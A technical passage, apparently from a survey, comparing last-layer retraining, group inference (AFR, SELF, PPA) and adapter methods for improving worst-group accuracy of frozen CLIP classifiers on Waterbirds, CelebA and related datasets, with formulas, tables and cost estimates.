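Hill and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, tried to find the explanation. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network trained for a long time gives all the training images of a class nearly the same embedding. The shared embedding, and therefore the head trained on it, would mostly reflect the largest group in the class. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so a head refitted on them might do better. They also hypothesized that gradient descent would move the new head towards the max-margin classifier, which some theoretical work connects with high worst-group accuracy.

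To test the first part, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where *K* is the number of classes, Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero when the spread within each class becomes tiny compared with the distance between classes. Hill and colleagues trained for more than three times the usual length, and it never came close to zero. Its values on training and held-out images also stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

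This test may be less decisive than it seems. Hill and colleagues give ResNet-50 a feature dimension of 100,352, which is 2,048 × 49, so they seem to have measured the features before the network averages them over 49 image positions to produce the 2,048 values the head receives. Those averages could collapse more than the features at each position do.

The second part of the hypothesis also failed. If the margin explained robustness, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out set should have had higher test accuracy. The correlation between the two was below 0.3 in every Waterbirds group, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on the online comments. The heads also moved slowly towards the max-margin classifier and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

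The remaining explanation is group balance. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. Retraining only the last layer also gave scores similar to those from training the whole network on data with the same group balance. Across the group ratios, the average correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and the online comments, and about 0.74 on CelebA.

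The free lunch came partly from a poor baseline. On CelebA and the online comments, training a whole network with class-balanced batches can reduce its worst-group accuracy as training goes on, and refitting only the last layer avoids this. When Hill and colleagues balanced neither stage, retraining on equally skewed data never gave a clear improvement. A few combinations of balancing methods still beat every fully trained network, so group balance may not explain everything.

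Neural collapse is unlikely to explain results on frozen CLIP, because the encoder has not been trained on the task's images. A CLIP user therefore has no reason to fit the head on a 5% split and discard the rest, and can instead fit a class-balanced head on all the training images. But group balance matters for any linear head, so worst-group accuracy will probably still suffer if one group dominates a class, as women do among blond people in CelebA.

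### Selecting images by disagreement

If group balance is what matters, the next question is how to improve it without knowing the groups. LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which looks for images on which two models disagree. In its main version, the models are a fully trained network and a copy saved early in the same training run:

1. Run both models on the held-out images and measure how much their predictions differ.
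2. Select the 20, 100 or 500 images with the largest differences.
3. Obtain class labels for those images only.
4. Continue training the existing last layer on them, using class-balanced batches.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to class *k*. If the first model gives "blond" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives 0.8, the divergence is 0.04. If the second gives 0.2 instead, the divergence is 1.15.

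LaBonte and colleagues also give a simplified argument for why this should find rare groups. Suppose both models add up the same core feature *c* and spurious feature *s*, with weights α and β. If α + β is the same for both models, their scores differ by

$$(\beta_1-\beta_2)(s-c)$$

The factor *s* − *c* is larger in magnitude when the background doesn't match the bird, because *s* and *c* then have opposite signs rather than the same sign. With *c* = 1, for example, it is −2 for a mismatched background (*s* = −1) and 0 for a matching one (*s* = 1). This holds whichever of the two models relies more on the background.

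SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.4% and 87.0% for group-balanced retraining. But the CelebA result doesn't seem to come from finding blond men, who made up only 2% of the images selected by disagreement, compared with about 1% of the held-out set. Selecting images the trained network misclassified raised their share to 25%, but worst-group accuracy was about the same (85% against 84% in that comparison).

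Choosing images at random gave 80.2% on CelebA, 6.5 points better than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, although the results varied widely between runs. Much of SELF's gain may therefore come from briefly adjusting the old head instead of fitting a new one, and from choosing the settings well. SELF's main version tries 27 combinations of set size, learning rate and early checkpoint, and picks one using group labels for half of the validation set.

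With CLIP frozen, one could compare a head saved early in training with the final head. Both would use the same features, which is necessary for the argument to hold. LaBonte and colleagues did not test this, so SELF's results on CLIP are unknown.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Another approach keeps all the held-out images but gives more weight to those that the first model gets wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set in the ordinary way. They then run it on the other 20% and record the probability *p̂*ᵢ that it gives to the correct class of each image. The weight of image *i* is

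$$\mu_i=\frac{b_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j b_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where *b*<sub>y</sub> is 1 divided by the number of images in class *y*, and γ controls how much extra weight the mistakes receive. If γ is zero, this is class-balanced retraining with loss weights. If γ is 4, an image whose correct class had a probability of 0.05 has about 37 times the weight of an image from the same class at 0.95.

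The new head minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2$$

where ℓᵢ is the usual loss on image *i* and *ŵ* stands for the weights of the first head. The penalty keeps the new head close to the old one, so that it doesn't sacrifice the large groups to fit a few difficult images.

The weights can balance groups without group labels. A 20% split of the Waterbirds training set has about 700 landbirds on land, 37 landbirds on water, 211 waterbirds on water and 11 waterbirds on land. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 in the two common groups and 0.3 in the two rare ones. With γ = 4, each common group has about 29% of the total weight and each rare group about 21%. Without the weights, the groups' shares would be 73%, 4%, 22% and 1%, in the order listed above.

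On ResNet-50 networks trained on the task, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 82.0% on CelebA. It took an average of 6% as much computation as ordinary training, on top of that training. Qiu and colleagues chose γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, but on Waterbirds they needed only five group-labelled images to get nearly the full improvement. Five images are too few to rank many settings reliably, so most settings probably worked.

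Tuning can't make AFR balance the groups in CelebA. The first model often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, and there are more than ten times as many blond women. If γ is large enough to give blond men a substantial share of the weight, blond women receive too much. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. When they used weights based on the true groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%.

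Zhu and colleagues report much lower scores for AFR on frozen CLIP:

| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | ERM head | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 54.2% | 7.9% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 55.0% | 11.9% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 86.2% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 26.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 27.0% | 28.3% | 70.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 93.2% | 84.6% | 90.3% |

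AFR beat the ordinary ERM head every time, but with ResNet-50 it never reached the zero-shot score. Zhu and colleagues don't investigate why and don't report settings specific to AFR, so the following explanations are inferences.

One possible cause is the small number of rare images. Because their weights are unequal, the 959 images in the Waterbirds example above are equivalent to only about 180 equally weighted ones, by the standard effective sample size formula (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights). Only 11 of the images show waterbirds on land, and a head on frozen CLIP may need more rare images than one on an encoder trained on the task.

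This can't explain the CelebA result, because a 20% split there has about 277 blond men. On CelebA, the ResNet-50 head fitted with AFR averaged 94.3% accuracy, almost the same as the ERM head's 94.7%, while DFR and PPA both averaged between 92% and 93%. This suggests the new head stayed too close to the first one. The penalty may have been too strong, or the example weights may have been too similar. For instance, if the first head's probabilities for the correct class range only from 0.45 to 0.55, γ = 4 gives the worst mistakes just 1.5 times the weight of the best predictions.

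Some of these problems might be avoidable, because a frozen encoder removes the need to set aside 20% of the images. One could divide the training set into five parts, predict each part with a head fitted on the other four, and use all the images with the resulting weights. This would raise the number of waterbirds on land from 11 to 56. Trying it would take little compute, but no one has published results on how well it works.

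### Project-Probe-Aggregate

AFR uses the first model's mistakes without trying to change them. PPA, which Zhu and colleagues designed for frozen CLIP, uses the text encoder to make the first model more biased, so that its mistakes reveal the groups more clearly.

**Removing the class-name directions.** Let *Z* be a matrix whose rows are the text embeddings of the class names, such as "a photo of a waterbird". PPA multiplies each image embedding *x* by

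$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

The projection subtracts the part of *x* that can be written as a combination of the text embeddings. The remainder, Π*x*, is at right angles to every class's text embedding, so the zero-shot classifier would give all classes the same score. With two classes, the projection removes only two of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

PPA trains a biased classifier by fitting a linear head on Π*x* to predict the class. The loss corrects for class size so that the head's mistakes reflect the spurious attribute rather than a general preference for the larger class.

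Zhu and colleagues explain why the projection should increase the bias with a linear regression model. Let *a* be the weight on the spurious feature before the projection and *a*′ its weight afterwards. Then

$$a'=a+\frac{r_s\cdot r_c}{r_s\cdot r_s}$$

Here *r*<sub>s</sub> is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features can't predict, and *r*<sub>c</sub> is the corresponding part of what the removed core features contributed. If the two are positively correlated, the weight on the spurious feature increases. For example, suppose the bird feature determines the label and the background matches it in 95% of images, with both features coded as ±1. A regression on both features gives the background a weight of zero. Removing the bird feature raises the background's weight to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

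In this model, the projection leaves the spurious feature unchanged. That may not hold for CLIP, because the text embedding of "waterbird" probably points partly towards water. Removing that direction would then remove some of the background too. Finding out whether the projection helps therefore requires experiments.

PPA splits the training images in each class into two pseudo-groups, those the biased head classified correctly and those it misclassified. The misclassified waterbirds should mostly be on land.

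On the Waterbirds training set with CLIP ResNet-50, the misclassified images included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the worst group (80.4% recall). These made up 44.3% of the roughly 102 misclassified images (precision). Just train twice (JTT), an older method that uses the errors of an ordinary model, had a similar recall of 78.6% but a precision of only 24.1%. Some of the other images PPA flagged may be landbirds on water, the other rare group, so its precision may be higher when both rare groups are counted.

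The pseudo-groups can contain some errors. Zhu and colleagues gave random group labels to a share of the training images and found that worst-group accuracy stayed high when the share was below 10%. On Waterbirds, if 10% of the true group labels were randomised, about half of the images in the small group labelled as waterbirds on land would show birds on water.

**Predicting the groups and adding up the weights.** A new linear head, this time on the original embeddings *x*, predicts the pseudo-group of each image. From here on, PPA works like the head with true group labels described earlier. It applies the same size correction, with strength τ, to the pseudo-groups, and then adds up the weights of the pseudo-groups in each class. The resulting linear classifier had these accuracies:

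| Dataset | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.3% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift | 90.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 96.8% |

PPA scored higher than DFR in the same comparison everywhere except on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where it scored 2.5 points lower. Hill and colleagues expected DFR to set an upper limit for last-layer methods that don't use group labels. That limit evidently depends on how much data is available to train the head, since PPA trains its head on the whole training set.

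The projection mattered most on CelebA, where removing it lowered ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, it fell by only two or three points, to 81.6% and 89.2%. With networks trained on the task, AFR also did worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds, so an ordinary model's errors seem to be a particularly poor guide to the groups in CelebA.

PPA's advantage over simpler heads can also be small. On Living-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of animal with several subtypes each, PPA raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy only from 84.0% with an ERM head to 85.0%. The gain was larger with ResNet-50, from 53.3% to 65.0%.

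### PPA without group-labelled validation images

For most datasets, Zhu and colleagues tried five values of τ and checked worst-group accuracy after each of 100 passes through the training data. Each reported test score therefore comes from whichever of up to 500 candidate heads did best on group-labelled validation images. Fixing τ at 1 made little difference. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was then 82.7% on Waterbirds, 91.1% on CelebA and 89.8% on MetaShift, but they still used group labels to decide when to stop training.

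Their only test without a validation set used BAR, a dataset of six actions that each have a typical location, such as climbing on a rock wall. The training set has 1,761 images with the typical locations and 36 without, and the test images all have unusual locations. Zhu and colleagues set τ to 1 and used the head from the last pass. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | ERM head | JTT | PPA |
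|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

The worst group was probably the 82 test images of people throwing, since all eight scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 82. If so, PPA beat the next-best method by two images with ResNet-50 and by one with ViT-L/14. The results suggest that PPA can work without group labels for choosing its settings, but they don't show that it works better than the alternatives then.

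### Retraining on text

CLIP puts images and sentences in the same space, so a head for image embeddings can also be fitted on text embeddings. *TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2025) uses this to retrain the last layer on text instead of images, which avoids the search for rare images. For Waterbirds, one could write equal numbers of sentences about waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. This requires knowing which attribute is spurious, but not labelling it in images.

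The main difficulty is that CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to lie in different regions of the shared space. Suppose the embedding of an image equals that of a matching sentence plus a fixed offset Δ. A head with weights *w* then scores the image *w* · Δ higher than the sentence. If landbird sentences score −1, waterbird sentences score +1, and *w* · Δ is 1.5, the matching images score 0.5 and 2.5. Both scores are positive, so the head would call every image a waterbird, even though it still scores waterbirds higher than landbirds.

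Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the sentences removes a fixed offset between them without any labels. But the averages also depend on the mix of classes. If 77% of the images show landbirds but only half of the sentences describe them, the two averages would differ even without an offset. A few class-labelled images can correct the constant term. A single correction won't be enough if the offset differs between groups.

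Zhu and colleagues' comparison includes two simpler ways to use text. The first adds the background to the zero-shot prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land". This lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 54.2% to 46.4% with ResNet-50 and from 26.5% to 25.4% with ViT-L/14, so describing every group is not enough to make a good head.

The second, a method by Chuang and colleagues, removes biased directions from the text embeddings and needs no training images. With ResNet-50, it reached 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA, similar to DFR's results in the same comparison. With ViT-L/14, it reached 68.8% and 76.1%, well below DFR's results. The method also reduced ResNet-50's average accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.4% to 78.7%.

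Text can correct part of a CLIP head's bias with little effort, but it is least likely to help with subjects that captions rarely describe, such as chest X-rays. PPA has the same limitation because it relies on the text embeddings of the class names.

### When a group label is worth paying for

Labelling every training example by group is rarely worthwhile if PPA works on the task. With ResNet-50, replacing PPA's inferred groups with the true ones added 2.5 points on Waterbirds and about half a point on CelebA and MetaShift. Labelling all 162,770 CelebA training images at five seconds each would take about 226 hours and add 0.4 points.

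Group labels for measuring accuracy are much more valuable. On CelebA with ResNet-50, the ERM head had an average accuracy of 94.7% and PPA 92.1%, so anyone without group labels would probably choose the ERM head. But its worst-group accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 91.1% for PPA. None of the methods in the table at the start can show whether a head's worst-group accuracy is low like ERM's or high like PPA's. The first images to label by group should therefore be a random sample from each class, set aside for comparing heads and for the final test.

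PPA's biased classifier could also reduce the labelling needed to find rare images for fitting a head. On the Waterbirds training set, labelling only the images it got wrong would take two or three labels to find each waterbird on land, instead of about 20. This would miss about a fifth of the rare images, but it would still be a suitable way to build a balanced set. A test set should not be built this way, because the misclassified images may be harder than the rest of their group.

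Group labels for fitting are most useful when the inferred groups are likely to be wrong. This can happen when the text encoder represents the class names poorly, or when most of the biased classifier's mistakes are caused by something other than the spurious attribute, such as blurred images or wrong class labels. If a small labelled sample shows that the rare group is hardly more common among the misclassified images than in the rest of its class, the inferred groups contain little information about the spurious attribute, and labelling enough images for DFR makes more sense.

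## Cost and accuracy compared with adapters

An adapter is a small neural network that turns an image embedding into another of the same length. Like a new head, it leaves CLIP frozen, but it changes the embeddings instead of the classifier. The classifier compares the new embedding with the text embeddings of the class names, as in zero-shot classification. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) found a way to train adapters for worst-group accuracy without group labels in the training set.

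### How an adapter works

For an image embedding *u*, the adapter computes

$$f(u)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1u)$$

With CLIP ResNet-50, *W*₁ reduces the embedding from 1,024 numbers to 128, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and *W*₂ expands the result back to 1,024 numbers. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into one, and the adapter and text embeddings together would amount to a linear head.

With σ, an adapter can separate classes that no linear classifier can, as an invented example shows. Pale waterbirds stand out against dark forest but not against pale water, and dark landbirds stand out against pale water but not against dark forest. Let *f* be +1 if the bird stands out and −1 if it doesn't, and let *b* be +1 for water and −1 for land. An image then shows a waterbird exactly when *f* and *b* differ. No weighted sum of *f* and *b* classifies all four groups correctly, but two hidden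 units, max(0, *f* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *f*), add up to 2 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird. An adapter is therefore useful if the embedding contains the core feature only in combinations like this one.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably make an adapter robust. With CLIP ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré's ordinarily trained adapter raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% (zero-shot) to 60.8%, but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 36.1%. (Their zero-shot scores differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, who used other prompts.) Zhang and Ré also found that worst-group accuracy was low when images of the same class but different groups had dissimilar embeddings. On CelebA, ordinary training did not bring those embeddings close together.

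### Contrastive adapters

Contrastive training tries to bring them together directly:

1. Make a first prediction for every training image from the frozen embeddings.
2. Take each image with a wrong first prediction as an anchor.
3. Draw "positives" for the anchor from images of the same class with correct first predictions. Draw "negatives" from the images of other classes that most resemble the anchor.
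4. Train the adapter to make the anchor more similar to its positives than to its negatives.
5. Alternate this with ordinary training towards the class's text embedding, repeating the wrongly predicted images until they are as numerous as the others in their class.

A waterbird in a forest might be an anchor, for example, with waterbirds on lakes as positives and landbirds in forests as negatives. Step 4 minimises

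$$\ell(u)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/\tau}}$$

where *P* is the number of positives *p*, *m* runs over the negatives, the adapter's outputs have length 1, and τ is 0.1. Suppose there is one positive with a similarity of 0.5 and one negative with a similarity of 0.7. The loss is then 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, it falls to 0.02.

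The adapter needs both contrastive and ordinary training. On Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 83.7% with both, 56.3% without the contrastive part and 60.7% without the ordinary part. The adapter without the contrastive part still trained on equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly predicted images, so balancing by initial predictions was not enough by itself.

The anchors can be a rough guide to the rare groups. Zhu and colleagues found that zero-shot mistakes on the Waterbirds training set included only 46.4% of the waterbirds on land, and these images made up 15.6% of the mistakes. Zhang and Ré's anchors may have been a better guide, because on Waterbirds and CelebA they took their first predictions from clusters of image embeddings instead of class names.

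### Tuning the projection layer

A method by You and colleagues lies between a new head and an adapter. It retrains CLIP's projection layer and freezes everything before it. They first train this layer in the ordinary way and collect the training images it misclassifies. They then train it to move the embeddings of those images towards a running average for their class and away from the embeddings of images in other classes. A second loss over the whole training set keeps the layer from overfitting the misclassified images. Removing that loss lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.3 points with ResNet-50 and 1.2 points with the vision transformer.

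If the text embeddings stay fixed, the retrained model is still a linear classifier of the features before the projection. Scaling an image's embedding to length 1 divides all its class scores by the same number, so it doesn't change the predicted class. In ViT-L/14, the projection layer has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 weights, four times as many as an adapter with 128 hidden units. A two-class head on the same features can express any two-class classifier that the retrained layer can produce, with only 2,048 weights. Any advantage of retraining the layer over training such a head must therefore come from how the training uses the data.

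You et al. tested their method and DFR on four datasets with two encoders, and DFR had the higher worst-group accuracy in six of the eight cases. Their method did better on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 (76.9% against 73.2%) and on MetaShift with the vision transformer (93.7% against 92.3%). It used no group labels in training, so coming close to DFR is a good result, but it trains hundreds of times as many weights as DFR.

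### Number of trained weights

For two classes and CLIP ResNet-50, the numbers are:

| Trained part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 × 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Image adapter, 128 hidden units | 2 × 1,024 × 128 | 262,144 |
| Image adapter and text adapter | 4 × 1,024 × 128 | 524,288 |

Zhang and Ré report 263,424 parameters for their adapter. The extra 1,280 would be consistent with 1,024 output biases and a normalisation layer with two parameters per hidden unit. They give the total as 1.03% of a model's parameters, but they base that percentage on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters, without CLIP's text encoder.

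The head and the adapters are all small in practice. In 32-bit format, the head takes up 8 kilobytes and the two adapters about 2 megabytes. An image adapter adds about 262,000 multiplications per image, while the encoder performs billions. A text adapter adds none per image, because the user can transform the class names once and store the results. A low weight count matters mainly when there are few training images, because a larger model overfits them more easily.

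### Images to encode

Both methods can work from stored embeddings, but they need different numbers of images. On CelebA, DFR can use anything from one balanced set to the whole validation set. A contrastive adapter normally uses the whole training set. The times below assume 500 images per second with a graphics processor and 10 without one:

| CelebA images | Number | With a graphics processor | Without | Storage at 1,024 numbers per image |
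|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced set | 728 | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 3 MB |
| Validation set | 19,867 | 40 seconds | 33 minutes | 81 MB |
| Training set | 162,770 | 5.4 minutes | 4.5 hours | 667 MB |

Choosing the adapter's settings also requires the validation embeddings. With suitable hardware, this difference hardly matters on CelebA. It becomes important with millions of images, a much larger encoder or a service that charges per embedding.

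### Time to fit and tune

Zhang and Ré trained a contrastive adapter on the Waterbirds embeddings from CLIP ResNet-50 in about 30 minutes. They made 100 passes through the data on one NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor from 2016.

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, timed several methods on the same machine with ViT-L/14. Their own method transforms both image and text embeddings to make them less dependent on the spurious attribute, and they measured the others for comparison:

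| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, subsampling | 128 seconds | 1,878 seconds |
| DFR, oversampling | 176 seconds | 2,662 seconds |
| Ordinary adapter | 161 seconds | 1,924 seconds |
| Contrastive adapter | 1,202 seconds | 20,602 seconds |

The ordinary adapter took about as long as DFR, so the hidden layer adds little time. The contrastive adapter took 9 to 11 times as long as subsampled DFR, and nearly six hours on CelebA, probably because it makes so many comparisons. In Zhang and Ré's settings for these datasets, each anchor comes with 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives, which all have to pass through the adapter. They found that even one positive and one negative per anchor improved greatly on zero-shot classification, so someone with little computing power could use far fewer.

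Half an hour is surprisingly long for DFR on CelebA, since fitting logistic regression to 728 stored embeddings should take seconds. The timed versions probably inferred groups for the whole training set, as Zhang and Ré's versions of DFR did. If so, a head fitted to a small labelled set has a larger speed advantage than the table shows.

Tuning takes several runs, which multiplies these times. Zhang and Ré tried three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At the speed in the table, nine CelebA runs would take about 51 hours for the contrastive adapter and under five hours for subsampled DFR. The contrastive adapter also has its own settings, including the numbers of positives and negatives.

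### Labels

A contrastive adapter needs no group labels for training, but Zhang and Ré used group-labelled validation images to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. When tuned this way, the adapter needs no fewer group labels than DFR, and the same is true of PPA.

The adapter also needs class labels for its training images. DFR on frozen CLIP needs them only for the held-out images, because the encoder is not trained on the task. On a new task without a labelled training set, DFR can therefore save more work on class labels than the adapter saves on group labels.

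An adapter can improve worst-group accuracy even with a small training set. When Zhang and Ré reduced the Waterbirds training set to 100 images, with only one in the smallest group, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above the zero-shot score. However, if they chose the adapter's settings on the usual validation set, as in their main experiments, they also used 1,199 group-labelled images for tuning.

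### Worst-group accuracy

In the best-known figures, contrastive adapters score better with ResNet-50 and DFR scores better with ViT-L/14. The scores in the table below come from Zhu and colleagues, except those in the fifth column. PPA is their linear head, which infers the groups in the training set.

| Encoder | Dataset | DFR | Contrastive adapter | Contrastive adapter, run by You and colleagues | PPA |
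|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 73.2% | 83.7% | 69.9% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 80.0% | 90.0% | 64.0% | 91.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 89.7% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 85.6% | 84.6% | 76.1% | 90.4% |

The adapter scores in the fourth column match those published by Zhang and Ré, who invented the adapter. Most of the DFR scores probably come from You and colleagues, so the comparison combines runs by two research groups. When You and colleagues ran both methods themselves, DFR did better in all four rows, and also on chest X-rays and MetaShift with both encoders. The reversal between encoders appears only when the adapter scores come from Zhang and Ré.

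The two sets of adapter scores are 26 points apart on CelebA with ResNet-50. On Waterbirds with the same model, the run by You and colleagues had an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 89.4% in the original, so it did badly overall, not just on a rare group. You and colleagues suggest that choosing negatives by similarity may require large batches, which they wanted to avoid. Smaller batches might explain the low scores, but Zhang and Ré found only a weak relation between batch size and worst-group accuracy.

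The differences with ViT-L/14 are small even if one accepts the original scores. DFR leads by 2.8 points on Waterbirds, where the adapter's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs. On CelebA, a one-point lead amounts to about two people if blond men are the worst group.

The gap may be larger with ResNet-50 because DFR trains on less data than the adapter. DFR's balanced set from Waterbirds has a few hundred images at most, while the adapter trains on all 4,795 training images. ResNet-50 embeddings also have more dimensions than those of ViT-L/14, so a small set constrains the last layer less. If ViT-L/14 also represents birds more clearly, a few hundred images could be enough for it but not for ResNet-50.

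PPA is a better comparison for the adapter than DFR because PPA and the adapter both use the full training set, infer which images are difficult, and are tuned for worst-group validation accuracy. PPA's linear head scored higher than the adapter in all four rows, though by about one point or less in three of them. The adapter's lead over DFR with ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that its hidden layer helps, since a linear head can produce the same gain with more data and a different loss.

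WiSE-FT, an even simpler linear head, did well on CelebA. It averages the weights of the zero-shot head and an ordinary trained head in proportions the user chooses. In Zhang and Ré's tests with ResNet-50, the zero-shot head had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% and the trained head 11.9%, but their mixture reached 85.6%, probably because they failed on different groups. On Waterbirds, the best mixture did no better than one of the two heads alone, so the method isn't dependable, though it takes little compute to try.

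### DFR without group labels in the literature

Zhang and Ré tested DFR in a nonstandard way. They assumed that the training set had no group labels, so they inferred the groups from whether the first predictions were correct. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, their two versions scored 51.9% and 65.9%, far below the 89.7% that Zhu and colleagues report for DFR with group labels. With ResNet-50, the Waterbirds scores were 51.3% and 63.9%, but two tables in Zhang and Ré's paper differ on which score belongs to subsampling and which to oversampling.

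On CelebA with ResNet-50, the oversampling version of DFR with inferred groups reached 89.6%, well above the 80.0% for DFR with true group labels and close to the contrastive adapter's 90.0%. This again suggests that the amount of training data can matter more than true group labels.

These scores still appear in newer papers. *SegDebias* (2025), which segments images to reduce background bias at test time, lists "DFR (Up)" at 65.9% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA. Both match Zhang and Ré's oversampling results for ViT-L/14. One should check whether the groups were known or inferred before using a DFR score as evidence against last-layer retraining.

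### One method with three trained parts

Zhu and colleagues also separated the training method from the part of the model it trains. They applied ERM and PPA to a linear head, to prompts and to a pair of adapters, one for images and one for text. The prompt version learns 16 vectors that take the place of the words around the class name. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training | Trained part | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 |
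|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Linear head | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.6% |
| ERM | Prompts | 61.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 26.7% | 91.9% |
| ERM | Adapters | 61.4% | 60.6% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| PPA | Linear head | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| PPA | Prompts | 83.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 93.7% |
| PPA | Adapters | 78.2% | 91.5% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 92.3% |

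The adapters beat the linear head in every column with ordinary training, but with PPA the linear head beat the adapters in five of the six columns, and the sixth differed by only 0.4 points. The adapters' advantage therefore seems to come from handling a poor training objective better. Once the objective corrects for the groups, their extra flexibility helps little on these datasets.

The comparison may favour the linear head somewhat, because the paper gives the same settings for all its methods and the adapters could need different ones. But the prompt version has no obvious advantage either, and it takes more computation because each training step runs forwards and backwards through the text encoder, whereas a linear head needs only the stored image embeddings.

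### Where adapters may still help

Adapters did much better than linear heads on some of Zhang and Ré's other datasets, even with ordinary training. On satellite images with 62 classes of land and building use, worst-group accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50 was 21.6% for the linear head and 41.3% for the adapter. On a dataset with 26 classes of objects, the figures were 32.0% and 61.3%. Combinations of features may matter more when there are many classes.

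Poor fitting could also explain part of this difference. On a ten-class dataset that combines two versions of the CIFAR-10 images, the trained linear head averaged 75.2%, while WiSE-FT, whose mixture is also linear, averaged 81.1%. A better linear head was therefore possible, and it might close some of the gap with the adapter (87.3%).

Contrastive training is less useful when the groups are similar in size. In Living-17, for example, the subtypes of each animal are about equally common in the training set. With ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré's ordinary adapter reached 70.7% there, compared with 62.0% for the contrastive one. The ordinary adapter also beat PPA's 65.0%, so a non-linear model may have an advantage on this dataset.

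### Newer encoders

Most of these comparisons use CLIP models from 2021. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested newer versions of CLIP and also SigLIP 2, which judges each image–text pair separately during training instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still poor, at 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. DFR reached 91.3% on a ConvNeXt version of CLIP.

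They also made 300,000 scenes by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then measured the cosine similarity between each scene's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. For vision transformers of the same size, the average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders trained on ImageNet labels.

If the relation were exact, a linear head's score for a scene would be its score for the object plus its score for the background. A head that gave every background the same score would then ignore backgrounds, and an adapter would add nothing. But the similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline, because embeddings of unrelated images can also be similar. If every pair of unrelated images had a cosine similarity of 0.8, an unrelated scene would have a similarity of 0.84 on this measure.

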